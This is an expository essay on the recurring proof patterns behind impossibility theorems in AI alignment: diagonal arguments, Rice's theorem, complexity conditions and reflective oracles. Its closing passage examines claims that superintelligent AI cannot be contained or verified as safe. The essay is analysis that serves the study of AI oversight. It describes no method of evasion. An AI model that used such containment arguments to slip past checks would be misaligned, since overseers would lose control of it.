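# Recurring proof patterns behind impossibility theorems in AI alignment

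## What an impossibility theorem says and what its proof needs

An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that nothing of a given kind can meet every requirement on a list. The oldest examples come from arithmetic and geometry. No fraction multiplied by itself gives 2, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that no construction with straightedge and compass turns a circle into a square of the same area. In the twentieth century, logicians, economists and physicists proved similar theorems about computer programs, voting procedures and theories of matter. Physicists usually call theirs "no-go theorems". More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, have applied several of these results to their own problems.

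Impossibility theorems in AI alignment include the claims that no program can certify every AI system as safe, that nobody can infer a person's goals from their behaviour alone, and that there is no fair way to combine many people's preferences. How much each theorem rules out depends on its exact assumptions, even though all three sound as if they rule out alignment altogether. These assumptions are easier to understand than they look, because most of the proofs reuse a few proof patterns, which are forms of argument that yield a theorem whenever certain ingredients are present.

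### The form of the theorem

Each of these theorems shows that every system in a domain fails at least one requirement. A requirement is a property that someone wants a system or procedure to have, often called a "desideratum" or "axiom" in the literature. The domain is the set of cases the theorem covers, such as all programs or all combinations of ballots.

An impossibility theorem's domain matters as much as its conclusion. Lindemann's theorem rules out squaring the circle with straightedge and compass. Archimedes had squared the circle some two thousand years earlier using a spiral, but the two results do not conflict because the spiral is outside the theorem's domain.

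Widening the domain of an impossibility theorem makes it stronger if the extra cases are candidates to rule out, and weaker if they are tests each candidate must pass. "No doctor anywhere can cure this disease" is a stronger claim than "no doctor in Leeds can cure it", because it rules out more doctors. "No doctor can cure every disease" is a much weaker claim than "no doctor can cure measles", because each doctor faces a harder test. Alignment theorems often cover all conceivable systems, which makes them sound sweeping, and also all conceivable inputs, which is often what makes them provable.

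Adding requirements or making them stricter makes it easier to prove that nothing meets them all, but we learn less from the proof.

### A complete example

Ann and Ben are asked whether a joke is acceptable. Ann says yes and Ben says no, so no rule that answers each question yes or no can always agree with both of them.

To prove this, suppose the rule exists. Its answer to the question about the joke must be yes, because it always agrees with Ann, and also no, because it always agrees with Ben. But the rule gives only one answer to each question, so it cannot exist.

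This is a proof by contradiction. We assume that the thing exists, derive two statements that cannot both be true, and conclude that it does not exist.

The proof relies on four assumptions. First, the domain includes a question on which Ann and Ben differ. Without any such questions, a rule that copies Ann would agree with both of them. Second, the rule's answer depends only on the question. A rule that also takes into account who is asking can answer yes to Ann and no to Ben. Third, the rule must answer every time, with no option of "people disagree about this". Fourth, the rule must agree perfectly with both Ann and Ben.

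An impossibility theorem can be true even when a fairly good rule is available. If Ann and Ben answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on ten, any rule contradicts exactly one of them on each of those ten, so it must contradict at least one of them five or more times. A rule that sides with Ann on five and Ben on the other five, and gives their shared answer everywhere else, agrees with each of them on 95 per cent of the questions. No rule can agree with both of them more often than that.

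### Which requirement to give up

A proof by contradiction shows that a set of assumptions cannot all hold, but not which of them is false. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a result showing that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so that physicists must abandon at least one. Which one to abandon is a matter of judgement, and physicists disagree about it.

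People have disagreed for more than eighty years about what one famous impossibility proof shows. Dardashti (2021) tells the history in *No-Go Theorems*. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no "hidden variables", meaning a deeper layer of physical facts, could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected a few years later that he had built the conclusion into his assumptions without justifying it. Few noticed, and in 1963 two physicists still called the proof "rather decisive". In 1966 John Bell showed that the formal proof did not support von Neumann's informal conclusion, and he later called the proof foolish. In 2010 Jeffrey Bub replied that Bell had misread it and that von Neumann had established something important.

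A proof can also depend on an assumption that isn't listed among the theorem's conditions. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the symmetries of space and time combine only trivially with the "internal" symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. Most physicists then stopped trying to combine them nontrivially. Within a few years, three groups did so without setting out to. They used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted, and the choice of algebra was not one of the five conditions. Dardashti points out that nobody found this solution by going through the listed conditions and weakening them.

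Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the assumptions of a no-go theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The proof shows that one combination fails to open the lock, which leaves the others to try. Their example is a land-use plan that the US Forest Service had to draw up in the 1990s for part of the Shoshone National Forest, where an oil company, local industries and government bodies preferred different plans. Arrow's theorem states that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of fairness requirements. The Forest Service went ahead despite this apparent obstacle and ended up with more durable plans.

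The Forest Service could avoid Arrow's result in two ways. First, Arrow's theorem allows every possible combination of rankings, but the legal process put the plans in a natural order. If each party likes a plan less the further it lies from that party's favourite along that order, and the number of votes is odd, majority voting always finds a winner. Second, the Forest Service wanted a plan that the parties would not challenge. For that, the parties only had to see the procedure as fair, and it did not have to meet all of Arrow's conditions.

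*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, takes this attitude furthest. It treats each of its sixteen formal results as an engineering specification that shows which requirement a designer might relax and what would be lost by doing so. It also says that impossibility results would count against this approach if their only practical lesson were to avoid the problem entirely. That is a fair test, because relaxing a requirement helps only if what remains is worth having, as it was for Ann and Ben, and an impossibility proof does not guarantee that.

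### Policies, reward functions and reductions

The alignment theorems repeatedly use the terms "policy" and "reward function". A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is dark, otherwise leave it at home". A reward function expresses a goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation. For example, it might assign minus ten to going out in the rain without an umbrella and minus one to carrying an umbrella under a clear sky.

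Domains built from policies or reward functions are large. With only twenty situations and two possible actions in each, there are more than a million deterministic policies, and the number of reward functions is infinite.

In domains of this size, a kind of policy can be extremely rare and still exist. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. But a set of measure zero can still have infinitely many members, as the fractions do among the numbers on a line, and engineers don't pick policies at random. So even if Yao is right about the measure, it doesn't settle whether a safe policy exists or whether training could find one.

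The other common tool is the reduction, a proof that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. Reductions can also show that a problem has no fast solution, as an example from school algebra illustrates. The product *xy* is half of (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*², so a fast way of squaring gives a fast way of multiplying. If fast multiplication were impossible, fast squaring would be impossible too. The direction is easy to get backwards. To prove that a new problem is hard, we show that a solution to it could be used to solve a problem already known to be hard.

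Bill Gasarch gives a stricter version in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Problem A reduces to problem B if a quick procedure turns every question of type A into a question of type B with the same answer. His example of B is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*² steps. Between fifteen and twenty other problems reduce to 3SUM and 3SUM reduces to them, so either all of them have a substantially faster method or none does. Most specialists believed that none did. In autumn 2026 Anthropic produced a method for 3SUM that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, and the reductions turn it into faster methods for the other problems too.

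In alignment, reductions usually start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs.

### Theorems that rest on a conjecture

Turing's theorem and the one about Ann and Ben are unconditional, meaning that their proofs need no unproved assumption. A conditional theorem has the form "if this conjecture is true, nothing meets the requirements". Such theorems are common when the requirement is speed. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) explains that complexity theory relies on assumptions because it lacks the tools to prove strong unconditional limits on how fast a computer can solve a problem. The best known assumption is P ≠ NP, the still unproved conjecture that some problems are slow to solve even though a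 computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

Yao gives an alignment example, claiming that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, a problem is in the class coNP if every "no" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, such as a situation in which the policy does something unsafe. A problem in the class is complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. Yao's claim therefore implies that a method for verifying safety quickly in all cases exists if and only if P = NP. Even if P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, many individual policies might be easy to verify. Yao presents the result as one of five proofs that alignment rests on a logical contradiction, a much stronger conclusion than coNP-completeness can support.

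A conditional theorem no longer establishes its conclusion once its assumption is disproved. In October 2026 this happened to the many theorems that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of simple three-part conditions. Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In 2016 Fortnow thought researchers were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this kind, including a stronger version of ETH, in the near future. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), in Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI published a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and that Anthropic followed with its own refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation from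 a month later.

Every theorem of the form "if ETH, then this problem is slow" is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is slow. Computational Complexity notes that the problem may be slow anyway. The new method doesn't give a faster algorithm for some famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because reducing that problem to 3-SAT produces too many variables.

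The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold. Theorems about growth rates describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Engineers checking a particular AI system care about inputs of a particular size, so they need a different theorem.

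Some conjectures have instead been proved, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which Fortnow had also listed as uncertain in 2016. That proof left Gasarch right about one of his four favourite assumptions.

### Five mechanisms and four patterns

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems that bear on AI and sorts them by what makes something impossible. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute by following rules. Indistinguishability covers cases where two situations look identical to the system but call for different responses. Induction concerns generalizing from cases already seen to new ones. A tradeoff involves requirements that can each be met alone but not all together. Intractability covers problems that a computer could solve in principle, but only with more time or memory than anyone has.

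Their verdict on the collection was mixed. They found some theorems too specific to be of much use and others dependent on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply, a problem the Coleman-Mandula theorem also had. They also concluded that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't rule out 99.9 per cent guarantees.

The survey groups results by what gets in the way. Most of the alignment results rely on one of four proof patterns, which differ in how they reach a contradiction and what they need to do so. A diagonal argument starts from a list that supposedly contains every object of some kind, then builds another object of that kind that differs from the *n*-th item at its *n*-th place. The new object should be on the list, but it differs from every item there. An underdetermination argument finds two hypotheses that fit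 the same data but call for different conclusions, so any method that sees only the data faces the same problem as the rule in the Ann and Ben example. A pivotal-voter argument changes ballots one at a time until the group's ranking flips. It then uses the fairness requirements to show that the voter whose change flipped the ranking always gets their way, which violates the requirement that no voter does. A base-rate argument takes two groups in which different shares of people have the property that a score predicts. It shows by arithmetic that an imperfect score that treats the groups equally on one measure of fairness must treat them unequally on another.

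## Diagonal arguments: Cantor, Turing and Gödel from one scheme

In 1891 Georg Cantor used a diagonal argument to prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used arguments of the same kind to find limits on what a formal theory can prove and what a program can compute. In 1969 F. William Lawvere showed that Cantor's proof, Gödel's and several others are cases of one theorem, which he stated in category theory, an abstract language for describing mathematical structures. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky restated the theorem using only sets and functions and also applied it to the halting problem.

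### The missing row

Take a square table whose rows and columns carry the same labels. Write *g*(*x*, *y*) for the entry in row *x* and column *y*, and *Y* for the set of values that entries can have. We also need a map *a* that turns every value in *Y* into a different value in *Y*. In other words, *a* has no fixed point, which would be a value that *a* returns unchanged. Now go down the diagonal and change every entry to make a new row *h*:

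*h*(*x*) = *a*(*g*(*x*, *x*))

This row cannot be in the table. If it were row *r*, its entry in column *r* would be *g*(*r*, *r*). By the definition of *h*, the same entry is *a*(*g*(*r*, *r*)). So *a* would return *g*(*r*, *r*) unchanged, which it never does.

In this example *Y* contains only 0 and 1, and *a* swaps them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
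| Row 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| New row *h* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new row differs from row 1 in column 1, from row 2 in column 2, and so on. If we add it to the table as row 5, the table needs a fifth column to stay square, and the same recipe produces another missing row.

The proof is unnecessary for a table this small, because there are 16 possible rows of four zeros and ones and the table has room for only four. The argument is useful for infinite tables, where counting the rows doesn't settle whether any are missing.

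The diagonal is only the most convenient choice. Yanofsky points out that the new row just has to differ from every old row somewhere. In the table above, we could build the new row by flipping the entries at row 1, column 2; row 2, column 1; row 3, column 4; and row 4, column 3. All four entries are 1, so the new row is 0, 0, 0, 0, which is also missing from the table. Since the proofs work without the diagonal, Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in them, and leaves the question open.

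### Cantor's theorem

Cantor's theorem implies that no list contains every set of whole numbers. Suppose *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on is such a list. Let *g*(*m*, *n*) be 1 if the set *S*ₘ contains the number *n*, and 0 if it doesn't. *Y* is again the set {0, 1}, and *a* swaps 0 and 1. The row *h* describes the set of all numbers *n* that *S*ₙ does not contain. If *S*₀ is the even numbers, the new set leaves out 0. If *S*₁ is the primes, the new set includes 1. The new set differs from every set on the list, because it contains *n* exactly when *S*ₙ does not.

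The scheme applies almost directly here, because every set of whole numbers corresponds to exactly one row of zeros and ones. Cantor wrote his rows with the letters *m* and *w*, as Roberts (2021) notes in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*. Roberts also works out how little the proof requires, which is mainly a way to use the same *x* as the label of both a row and a column.

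Cantor's theorem implies a limit on computers. Every program is a finite text, so we can list all programs, shortest first and then alphabetically. Each set of whole numbers gives a yes-or-no problem, namely whether a given number is in the set. No list contains all of these problems, so some of them can't be solved by any program. But this argument doesn't give an interesting example of such a problem.

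### The halting problem

Turing applied the scheme to computer programs. With all programs numbered, let *g*(*m*, *n*) be 1 if program *m* eventually stops on input *n*, and 0 if it runs forever. *Y* and *a* are as before. A program with the row *h* would stop on input *n* exactly when program *n* runs forever on input *n*. Every program has a row in the table, and *h* differs from all of them, so no such program exists.

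No program has the row *h*, and this leads to a contradiction once we assume that some program *H* can calculate every entry in the table. We could then write a program *D* that takes a number *n* and uses *H* to find *g*(*n*, *n*). *D* stops if the entry is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. Its row would be *h*, which is impossible, so *H* does not exist.

The proof also requires encoding programs as numbers, so that one program can be the input to another, and checking that *D* is a program if *H* is. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

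A similar argument fails to rule out interpreters, which are programs that run any other program on any input, because some programs never return an answer. Consider a program that runs program *n* on input *n* and returns the opposite answer, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. When its input is its own number, it runs itself again and again and never returns an answer. The possible outcomes are therefore 0, 1 and no answer. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves "no answer" unchanged, so the map has a fixed point and the proof fails. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, also locates the contradiction in deciding whether programs will stop, which a program cannot always do even though it can run them all.

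A third truth value does not always remove the paradox. We can avoid trouble with "this sentence is false" by calling it meaningless instead of true or false, but the paradox returns with "this sentence is false or meaningless". Yanofsky describes the matching map, which turns "true" into "false" and turns both "false" and "meaningless" into "true". This map has no fixed point, so none of the three values is consistent for the sentence. Programs avoid this second paradox because no program can turn every "no answer" into a 1, which would require detecting that a computation will never stop.

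### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem applies to formal theories that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, there are statements of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

To apply the scheme, we number all the formulas that describe a property of one number, such as "*n* is even". We write *g*(*m*, *n*) for the sentence that results from putting *n* into formula *m*. If formula 7 is "*n* is even", then *g*(7, 12) is "12 is even". *Y* is the set of all sentences of arithmetic. The function *a* turns a sentence *S* into the sentence "*S* has property *E*", where *E* can be any property of sentences that arithmetic can express using their code numbers. Then *h*(*n*) is the sentence "the result of putting *n* into formula *n* has property *E*".

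This time the row *h* is in the table, and most of the extra work is in proving this. Putting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation on codes, and arithmetic can represent every mechanical operation on whole numbers. So *h* comes from one of the numbered formulas, say formula *r*. Putting *r* into formula *r* gives a sentence *G*. The theory proves that *G* is equivalent to the sentence "*G* has property *E*", although the two are different strings of symbols. This result is called the diagonal lemma.

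The philosopher W. V. Quine built a similar sentence in English, which refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". He took the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and put a quoted copy of the phrase in front of it.

Gödel chose "has no proof" as the property *E*, so he also had to show that arithmetic can express provability. A proof is a finite text that can be checked mechanically, so arithmetic can express "some number is the code of a proof of *S*". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence *G* equivalent to "*G* has no proof".

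Suppose the theory proves *G*. Then a proof exists, and verifying it takes only arithmetic, so the theory also proves "*G* has a proof". But *G* is provably equivalent to "*G* has no proof", so the theory proves that too and is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

Consistency alone does not rule out a proof of the negation of *G*. The negation is equivalent to "*G* has a proof", which is false, but a consistent theory can prove false statements. This half of Gödel's argument needs a stronger assumption, such as that the theory proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with this mechanically checkable property". J. Barkley Rosser later chose a more elaborate *E* for which consistency is enough.

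Alfred Tarski's theorem comes from choosing "is not true" as *E*. If a theory could define truth for its own sentences, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true, and the theory would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory of this kind can express provability but not truth.

### Reading the scheme backwards

The diagonal lemma uses the scheme in reverse. If the row *h* does occur in the table, as row *r*, the same calculation shows that *a* leaves *g*(*r*, *r*) unchanged. This is Lawvere's fixed-point theorem: if every function from labels to *Y* has a row in the table, every map on *Y* has a fixed point.

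This theorem is of very little use when all functions are allowed. Higuchi shows that a complete table then exists only if *Y* has exactly one value. The theorem becomes useful when only certain functions are allowed, such as those a program can compute. The table then needs fewer rows, and fewer maps need a fixed point.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem is the best-known example. Let *f* be a program that always finishes and turns any program into another program. The theorem states that some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). Here *g*(*m*, *n*) is the program whose number program *m* returns on input *n*, *a* is *f*, and *Y* is the set of programs, where two programs count as the same if they behave alike.

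The proof must also handle entries that don't exist, because program *m* may run forever on input *n*. Kleene's solution was to postpone the calculation. For each *n*, let *q*(*n*) be a program that first computes *g*(*n*, *n*) and then runs the result as a program. We can always write *q*(*n*), even if it never finishes running. The rule that takes *n* to *f*(*q*(*n*)) is therefore computable, so some program *r* carries it out. Now let *e* be *q*(*r*). When *e* runs, it computes what program *r* returns on input *r*, which is *f*(*q*(*r*)) = *f*(*e*), and then runs that program.

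If *f* turns each program into one that prints the original program's number, then *e* prints its own number. If *f* moves to the next program in the numbering, then *e* and the program after it behave identically, even though *f* leaves no number unchanged. If *f* reverses every 0 and 1 that a program returns, *e* can be a program that never returns anything.

The proof shows how to write *e*. Programs can therefore contain and use complete descriptions of themselves without paradox. The halting problem is unsolvable because *H* would have to give a definite and correct answer about every program, including those that use *H* to do the opposite of what it predicts.

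### When answers are probabilities

If an answer can be any probability from 0 to 1, "do the opposite" becomes the map from *p* to 1 − *p*, which has a fixed point at one half. In fact, every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This is because its graph starts on or above the line where output equals input at 0, and ends on or below that line at 1. The graph has no jumps, so it must meet the line.

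The diagonal argument therefore yields no contradiction if every allowed map is continuous. It then cannot rule out a complete table, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

A map with a jump can still lack a fixed point. For example, the map that gives 1 below one half and 0 from one half upwards has none. If we allow any value from 0 to 1 when the input is exactly one half, the graph gains a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal, so one half becomes a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this idea to maps that return sets of values. Two constructions use the theorem to avoid the paradoxes, but both must leave some vagueness exactly at the jump.

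### Probabilistic truth predicates

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate, a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of its own language. In 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed instead that the language contain a symbol *P* for the probability of its own sentences. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reviews the usual responses to Tarski, such as defining truth in a separate, richer language or leaving some sentences undefined. The Second approach also leaves many ordinary sentences about the language undefined.

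*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to their paper, gives two requirements for *P*. First, *P* must be coherent, which roughly means that we can assign weights to all the possible worlds that fit the theory's axioms so that *P*(*S*) is the total weight of the worlds in which *S* is true. Second, *P* should describe itself correctly. In its strictest form, this requirement says that *P*(*S*) lies strictly between two fractions *c* and *d* if and only if *P* gives probability 1 to the sentence "*P*(*S*) lies strictly between *c* and *d*".

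No *P* meets that requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence *G* equivalent to "*P*(*G*) is less than 1". If *P*(*G*) is less than 1, then by the requirement *P* assigns probability 1 to "*P*(*G*) is less than 1". That sentence is equivalent to *G*, so *P*(*G*) is 1, which is a contradiction. If *P*(*G*) is 1, then *P* also assigns probability 1 to "*P*(*G*) is less than 1", and by the requirement, *P*(*G*) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

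The solution is to keep only half of the requirement. If *P*(*S*) lies strictly between *c* and *d*, then *P* gives probability 1 to the sentence that states this, but the reverse need not hold. Take a sentence *G* equivalent to "*P*(*G*) is less than 0.4". If *P*(*G*) were below 0.4, *P* would give probability 1 to *G*. If *P*(*G*) were above 0.4, *P* would give probability 0 to *G*. Both cases are contradictory, so *P*(*G*) is exactly 0.4. *P* therefore gives probability 1 to "*P*(*G*) is between 0.3999 and 0.4001", and to any narrower range around 0.4, but it gives probability only 0.4 to "*P*(*G*) is less than 0.4".

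The proof that such a *P* exists maps each coherent probability function to the set of coherent functions that describe it correctly in this weaker sense. By Kakutani's theorem, some function belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly.

The construction gives up exact precision, and although *P* satisfies the weaker requirement, it cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that *P* cannot assign even a small positive probability to the combined statement that it is coherent and that a version of the principle holds. This rules out a hoped-for way to strengthen the system, which was to start from a small positive probability and repeatedly condition on the statement.

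Kakutani's theorem also gives no method for calculating *P*. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a later construction, by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author, in which *P* is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make an endless series of guesses that converge on each probability. In general, no program can tell how close the current guess is.

Christiano and his co-authors concluded that Tarski's theorem results partly from demanding infinite precision. That is right for individual sentences such as *G*, but an impossibility theorem of the same kind applies when *P* has to assign probability 1 to a general principle about all its own values.

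### Reflective oracles

In the game Matching Pennies, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Ben wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that make definite choices, have each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If Ann chooses heads, Ben chooses tails, but then Ann chooses tails too, and Ben chooses heads. No pair of choices is stable, because Ann copies Ben and Ben does the opposite of Ann, so the combined map has no fixed point. If the programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes.

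Game theorists deal with this by letting players choose at random. But they treat players as special objects that a game's description must list, even though real players are ordinary parts of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted agents that could reason about other agents the same way they reason about rocks or clouds.

An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program stops, cannot in general predict programs that themselves consult it. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program *M* return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where *M* may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

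Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half the time, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.5. This is consistent because the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.3. Fallenstein and colleagues used Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

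An agent with two options, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the expected payoffs of the two options, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program that returns 1 with probability (1 + *u*₁ − *u*₀)/2 does so with probability greater than one half exactly when option 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes.

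In Matching Pennies, suppose the oracle's answers made Ann choose heads more than half the time. Tails would then be strictly better for Ben, so he would always choose it, and Ann would always choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every case except the one where both players choose heads exactly half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. In games with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. They all have to share that oracle, so the result doesn't explain how independent players would coordinate.

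The oracle avoids the contradiction only by giving unreliable answers exactly at the threshold. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could contain a copy of its code, use it to calculate the chance of a yes answer about itself, and then reliably do the less likely thing, so the oracle would be wrong about that program.

Limit-computable reflective oracles exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct strategies for any game that a program can describe. Each player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a property called a grain of truth. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the game's rules at the start.

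### Beliefs about beliefs

Diagonal arguments also establish limits on what players can believe about each other. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published the best-known example in 2006. Suppose Ann believes that Ben assumes that Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong. Does Ann believe that Ben's assumption is wrong?

Here, a player's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. In each complete state of mind Ann could have, she considers some of Ben's states of mind possible, and the same holds for Ben. Ann believes a claim about Ben if it holds in every state she considers possible. She assumes it if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which it holds.

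If Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes about her is true. His assumption is then right in every state that seems possible to her, so she does not believe that it is wrong. If she does not believe that it is wrong, then it is right in at least one state that seems possible to her. But in that state he assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

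*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) reduced this to a single table. The rows and columns are Ann's possible states of mind. The entry in row *x* and column *y* is 1 if Ann, when in state *x*, thinks Ben may be in a state where he thinks she may be in state *y*. *Y* is the set {0, 1}, and *a* swaps its two elements. The row *h* describes the states in which Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong.

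The proof must also show that *h* is in the table. Suppose that for every property of Ann's states there is a state in which she considers at least one of Ben's states possible and believes that Ben assumes that property. Then the row for that state matches the property exactly. So every property, including *h*, has a row, which is the contradiction. Abramsky and Zvesper extended the argument to chains of any length, such as Ann believing that Ben believes that Carol assumes something.

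It follows that no model of a game can contain every belief players could have about each other that is expressible in the model's own first-order language. This matters because some analyses of games assume completeness of this kind. Models can still be complete for smaller collections of beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler built one that is complete for properties expressible without negation, and Abramsky and Zvesper found more using standard methods from computer science. Without negation, no expressible operation swaps true and false, so the map *a* is no longer available. These models have to leave out the property that caused the paradox, so no player in them can assume that Ann believes Ben's assumption is wrong.

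## From the halting problem to claims that AI safety cannot be verified

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they are safe. Since 2021 several papers have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. The theorem is correct, but its implications for AI safety depend on the papers' assumptions about AI systems.

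### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same output for every input either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker, which could tell for any program and input whether running the program would do something unsafe, such as deleting all your files. To find out whether program *T* stops on input *I*, we could write a program with two steps:

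1. Run *T* on *I* in a sealed simulation, where it can't affect anything else.
2. Delete all the files.

This program deletes the files if and only if *T* stops on *I*. We can give it to the checker without running it and learn from the result whether *T* stops on *I*. No program can determine this for every *T* and *I*, so the perfect checker doesn't exist.

The general proof replaces the second step with a program *q* that has the property in question. The new program takes an input *y*, runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result and then does whatever *q* does with *y*. If *T* stops, the new program computes the same thing as *q*, so it has the property. If *T* runs forever, the new program never answers. If programs that never answer lack the property, a checker for it would again solve the halting problem. If they have it, we choose a *q* that lacks it and swap the checker's answers. The proof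 doesn't depend on what "unsafe" means, so it also works for other properties, such as "polite".

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. A checker can read the text and approve a program only if it contains no instruction for deleting files. If there is no other way to delete files, no approved program will delete any. The checker will also reject some harmless programs, such as one whose delete instruction never runs because it comes after an endless loop. So the theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one whose approvals are always right.

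### Superintelligence as a program that runs programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to superintelligence. It follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as an AI smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper splits containment into two tasks: predicting whether a program will harm people, and blocking it if it will. To prove that the first task is impossible in general, the paper uses the two-step program above with "harm humans" as its second step.

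An undecidability theorem about programs in general does not by itself apply to superintelligence, because most programs are not superintelligent. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" connects the two by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. It also points out that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell in general whether a program is superintelligent.

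Alfonseca and colleagues consider building only the kinds of programs that people can verify. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, does this for applications such as train scheduling. They reject this approach for superintelligence because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need to use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero. But an error can also be a refusal to run a harmless program, and a checker that makes only such errors never lets a harmful program through.

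The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The release quotes Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that the result in effect makes a containment algorithm "unusable". That doesn't follow, because a checker that refuses permission whenever it hasn't finished within an hour is usable if it approves enough useful programs in that time.

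### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

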